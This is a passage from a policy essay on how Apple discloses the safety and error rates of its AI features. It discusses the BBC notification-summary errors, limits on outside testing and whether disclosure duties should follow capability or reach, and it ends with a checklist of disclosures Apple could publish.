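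Processing data on the phone doesn't settle every privacy question either. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) points out that it establishes where the computing happens, but not which apps' data the system combines, what it keeps or what it does with the result. The paper examines public documents on four systems: Apple's models, Apple's servers, Google's Android system and Microsoft's Recall. In each case, the documents supported only broad limits on access to data. Chung and Badhe work for Google, which is both Apple's partner and its competitor, but they didn't rate Google's system any higher on this point.

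Apple can recover some of the missing information through feedback. Users can report a bad summary, and Li and colleagues list user and developer feedback among the things Apple uses to improve its features. These reports help Apple find recurring faults. In the illustration above, if users reported one serious error in a thousand, Apple would still receive 100 reports a day.

Apple can't calculate an error rate from user feedback, because it doesn't know how many errors people missed or ignored. The BBC errors were noticed because they concerned public events that anyone could check. A false summary of a message from a relative might be just as harmful, but only the recipient could notice it. Apple could at least publish the number of reports it receives, but the BBC noted in December 2024 that Apple had not.

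Outside testing avoids the privacy problem because researchers use texts they have written or collected themselves. Through the developer framework, they can run thousands of texts and compare Apple's phone model with others. But the framework gives them the general model without the adapter that Apple trained for its own summaries. This creates what Pandey and colleagues call an "accountability gap", in which outsiders can't test the set-up behind Apple's published figures and can only measure one that Apple's own features don't use.

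Apple could close much of the gap by letting approved researchers send texts to the real notification feature and showing them which version of the model answered. It already does something similar for security researchers, who can run a copy of its server software.

Privacy also places few limits on the tests Apple runs before release. Apple can use public headlines, invented messages, and messages that volunteers agree to share. Its privacy design therefore explains why it doesn't monitor its models in use, but not why it has published no safety results since 2024. Because Apple sees so little after release, it has more reason than its competitors to measure carefully beforehand.

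### Capability, reach or both

Frontier safety frameworks and the American state laws on frontier AI tie most disclosure to a model's capability, or to training compute as a rough substitute. The argument for this is that tests for catastrophic risks are expensive and only the most powerful models are likely to need them. The BBC case is the best objection, because if disclosure duties depended on capability alone, Apple would owe the public no information about a feature that had repeatedly put false news on people's phones.

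According to The Decoder, AI Forensics also points to the phone model's huge number of users, which it says could qualify the model as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. The journalists' groups that criticised the news summaries were also worried about the effect on the public, whatever the model's abilities, but they wanted Apple to withdraw the feature, which is a different demand from disclosure.

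Reach is too broad a test. Autocorrect reaches almost everyone with a phone and often makes mistakes, yet hardly anyone would want a safety report on it. Apple made a similar complaint in 2024, when it told shareholders that a report on its use of AI would have to include crash detection. Apple's defenders could add that having millions of users doesn't make a feature more dangerous to each of them, and that the benefits also grow with the number of users.

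That last argument is correct about the risk to each person, but it leaves out the cost of testing. Checking summaries in Korean takes about the same work for a thousand users as for ten million, so the cost per user is tiny for a company like Apple. A small start-up could reasonably say that it can't afford such tests.

A sensible rule would use capability to decide whether a developer must test for dangerous abilities, and reach to decide how precisely it must measure ordinary errors. If reach alone brought Apple under rules written for systemic risk, it might have to produce a long assessment of weapons risks for a phone model whose known faults are stereotypes and false summaries. The duty to measure ordinary errors could be limited to features that write about people, give them information or act for them, which would exclude autocorrect and crash detection.

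Apple could also borrow an idea from the frontier labs' frameworks and decide in advance what result would stop a release. For news summaries, it could set an error rate at which it would switch the feature off, and a lower rate it would have to reach before switching it back on.

### A checklist

The six items below are ones that Apple could publish without giving up its privacy design. The costs are rough judgments.

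| What to look for | Who already does it | Likely cost to Apple | Does Apple do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and harm rates by feature and language | Anthropic publishes rates for many types of risk, though not in this form | Several people's work for a year, for each feature | No |
| Known limits | Anthropic, including ways in which a new model got worse | Little work, some embarrassment | Partly, in on-screen warnings and advice to developers |
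| Outside tests | Anthropic, which invites METR and others | Access and technical support for researchers | No published safety tests by named outside organisations |
| Incident reports | Anthropic describes some incidents in its system cards | Time to investigate, and bad publicity | No |
| A short statement on dangerous capabilities | Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at much greater length | A few more tests and a page or two of text | No |
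| A page tracking each commitment | Anthropic | A few days' work a year, and some legal risk | None found by early December 2026 |

Error rates and incident reports are the most important of these items for Apple, because they deal with harm that its products have already caused.

A useful error rate would count false summaries separately from clumsy ones and give figures for both typical and deliberately difficult texts. Apple could afford to measure this. In 2026 it had graders compare the quality of its models' answers in 25 languages. Checking 30,000 notification summaries in each language would mean 750,000 checks. At a minute each, they would take 12,500 hours, or a year's work for six to seven people. When Apple tested its new dictation system, graders judged how well the text captured the speaker's meaning, among other qualities. They could judge summaries in much the same way.

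Apple's warning that notification summaries may change the meaning of a headline is honest, but it doesn't help users decide when to be careful. If Apple's tests showed, for example, that errors were more common when the feature combined several stories, telling users that would be much more useful.

Outside tests are useful mainly when the testers had the product that people actually use. A favourable report on the general phone model would be weak evidence about notification summaries, and even weaker evidence about Siri AI, which runs on Apple's servers.

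An incident report on the BBC case could have been short, covering the cause, the number of complaints, the changes Apple made, and the error rate before and after them. Apple could have written most of it without anyone's private data by running the public headlines through the feature again. Apple already lists the security flaws it fixes in its software updates, and it could use the same format for these reports.

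The statement on dangerous capabilities matters mainly for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, and a bare assurance that the model is safe shouldn't count.

A page on commitments would cost Apple the least, but it may also be the option its lawyers like least. If Apple described on its own website how it was keeping its promises, regulators could more easily treat a false description as deceptive, which would also make the page more valuable to the public than the White House's announcement. To write the page, Apple would have to disclose which version of the commitments it signed.
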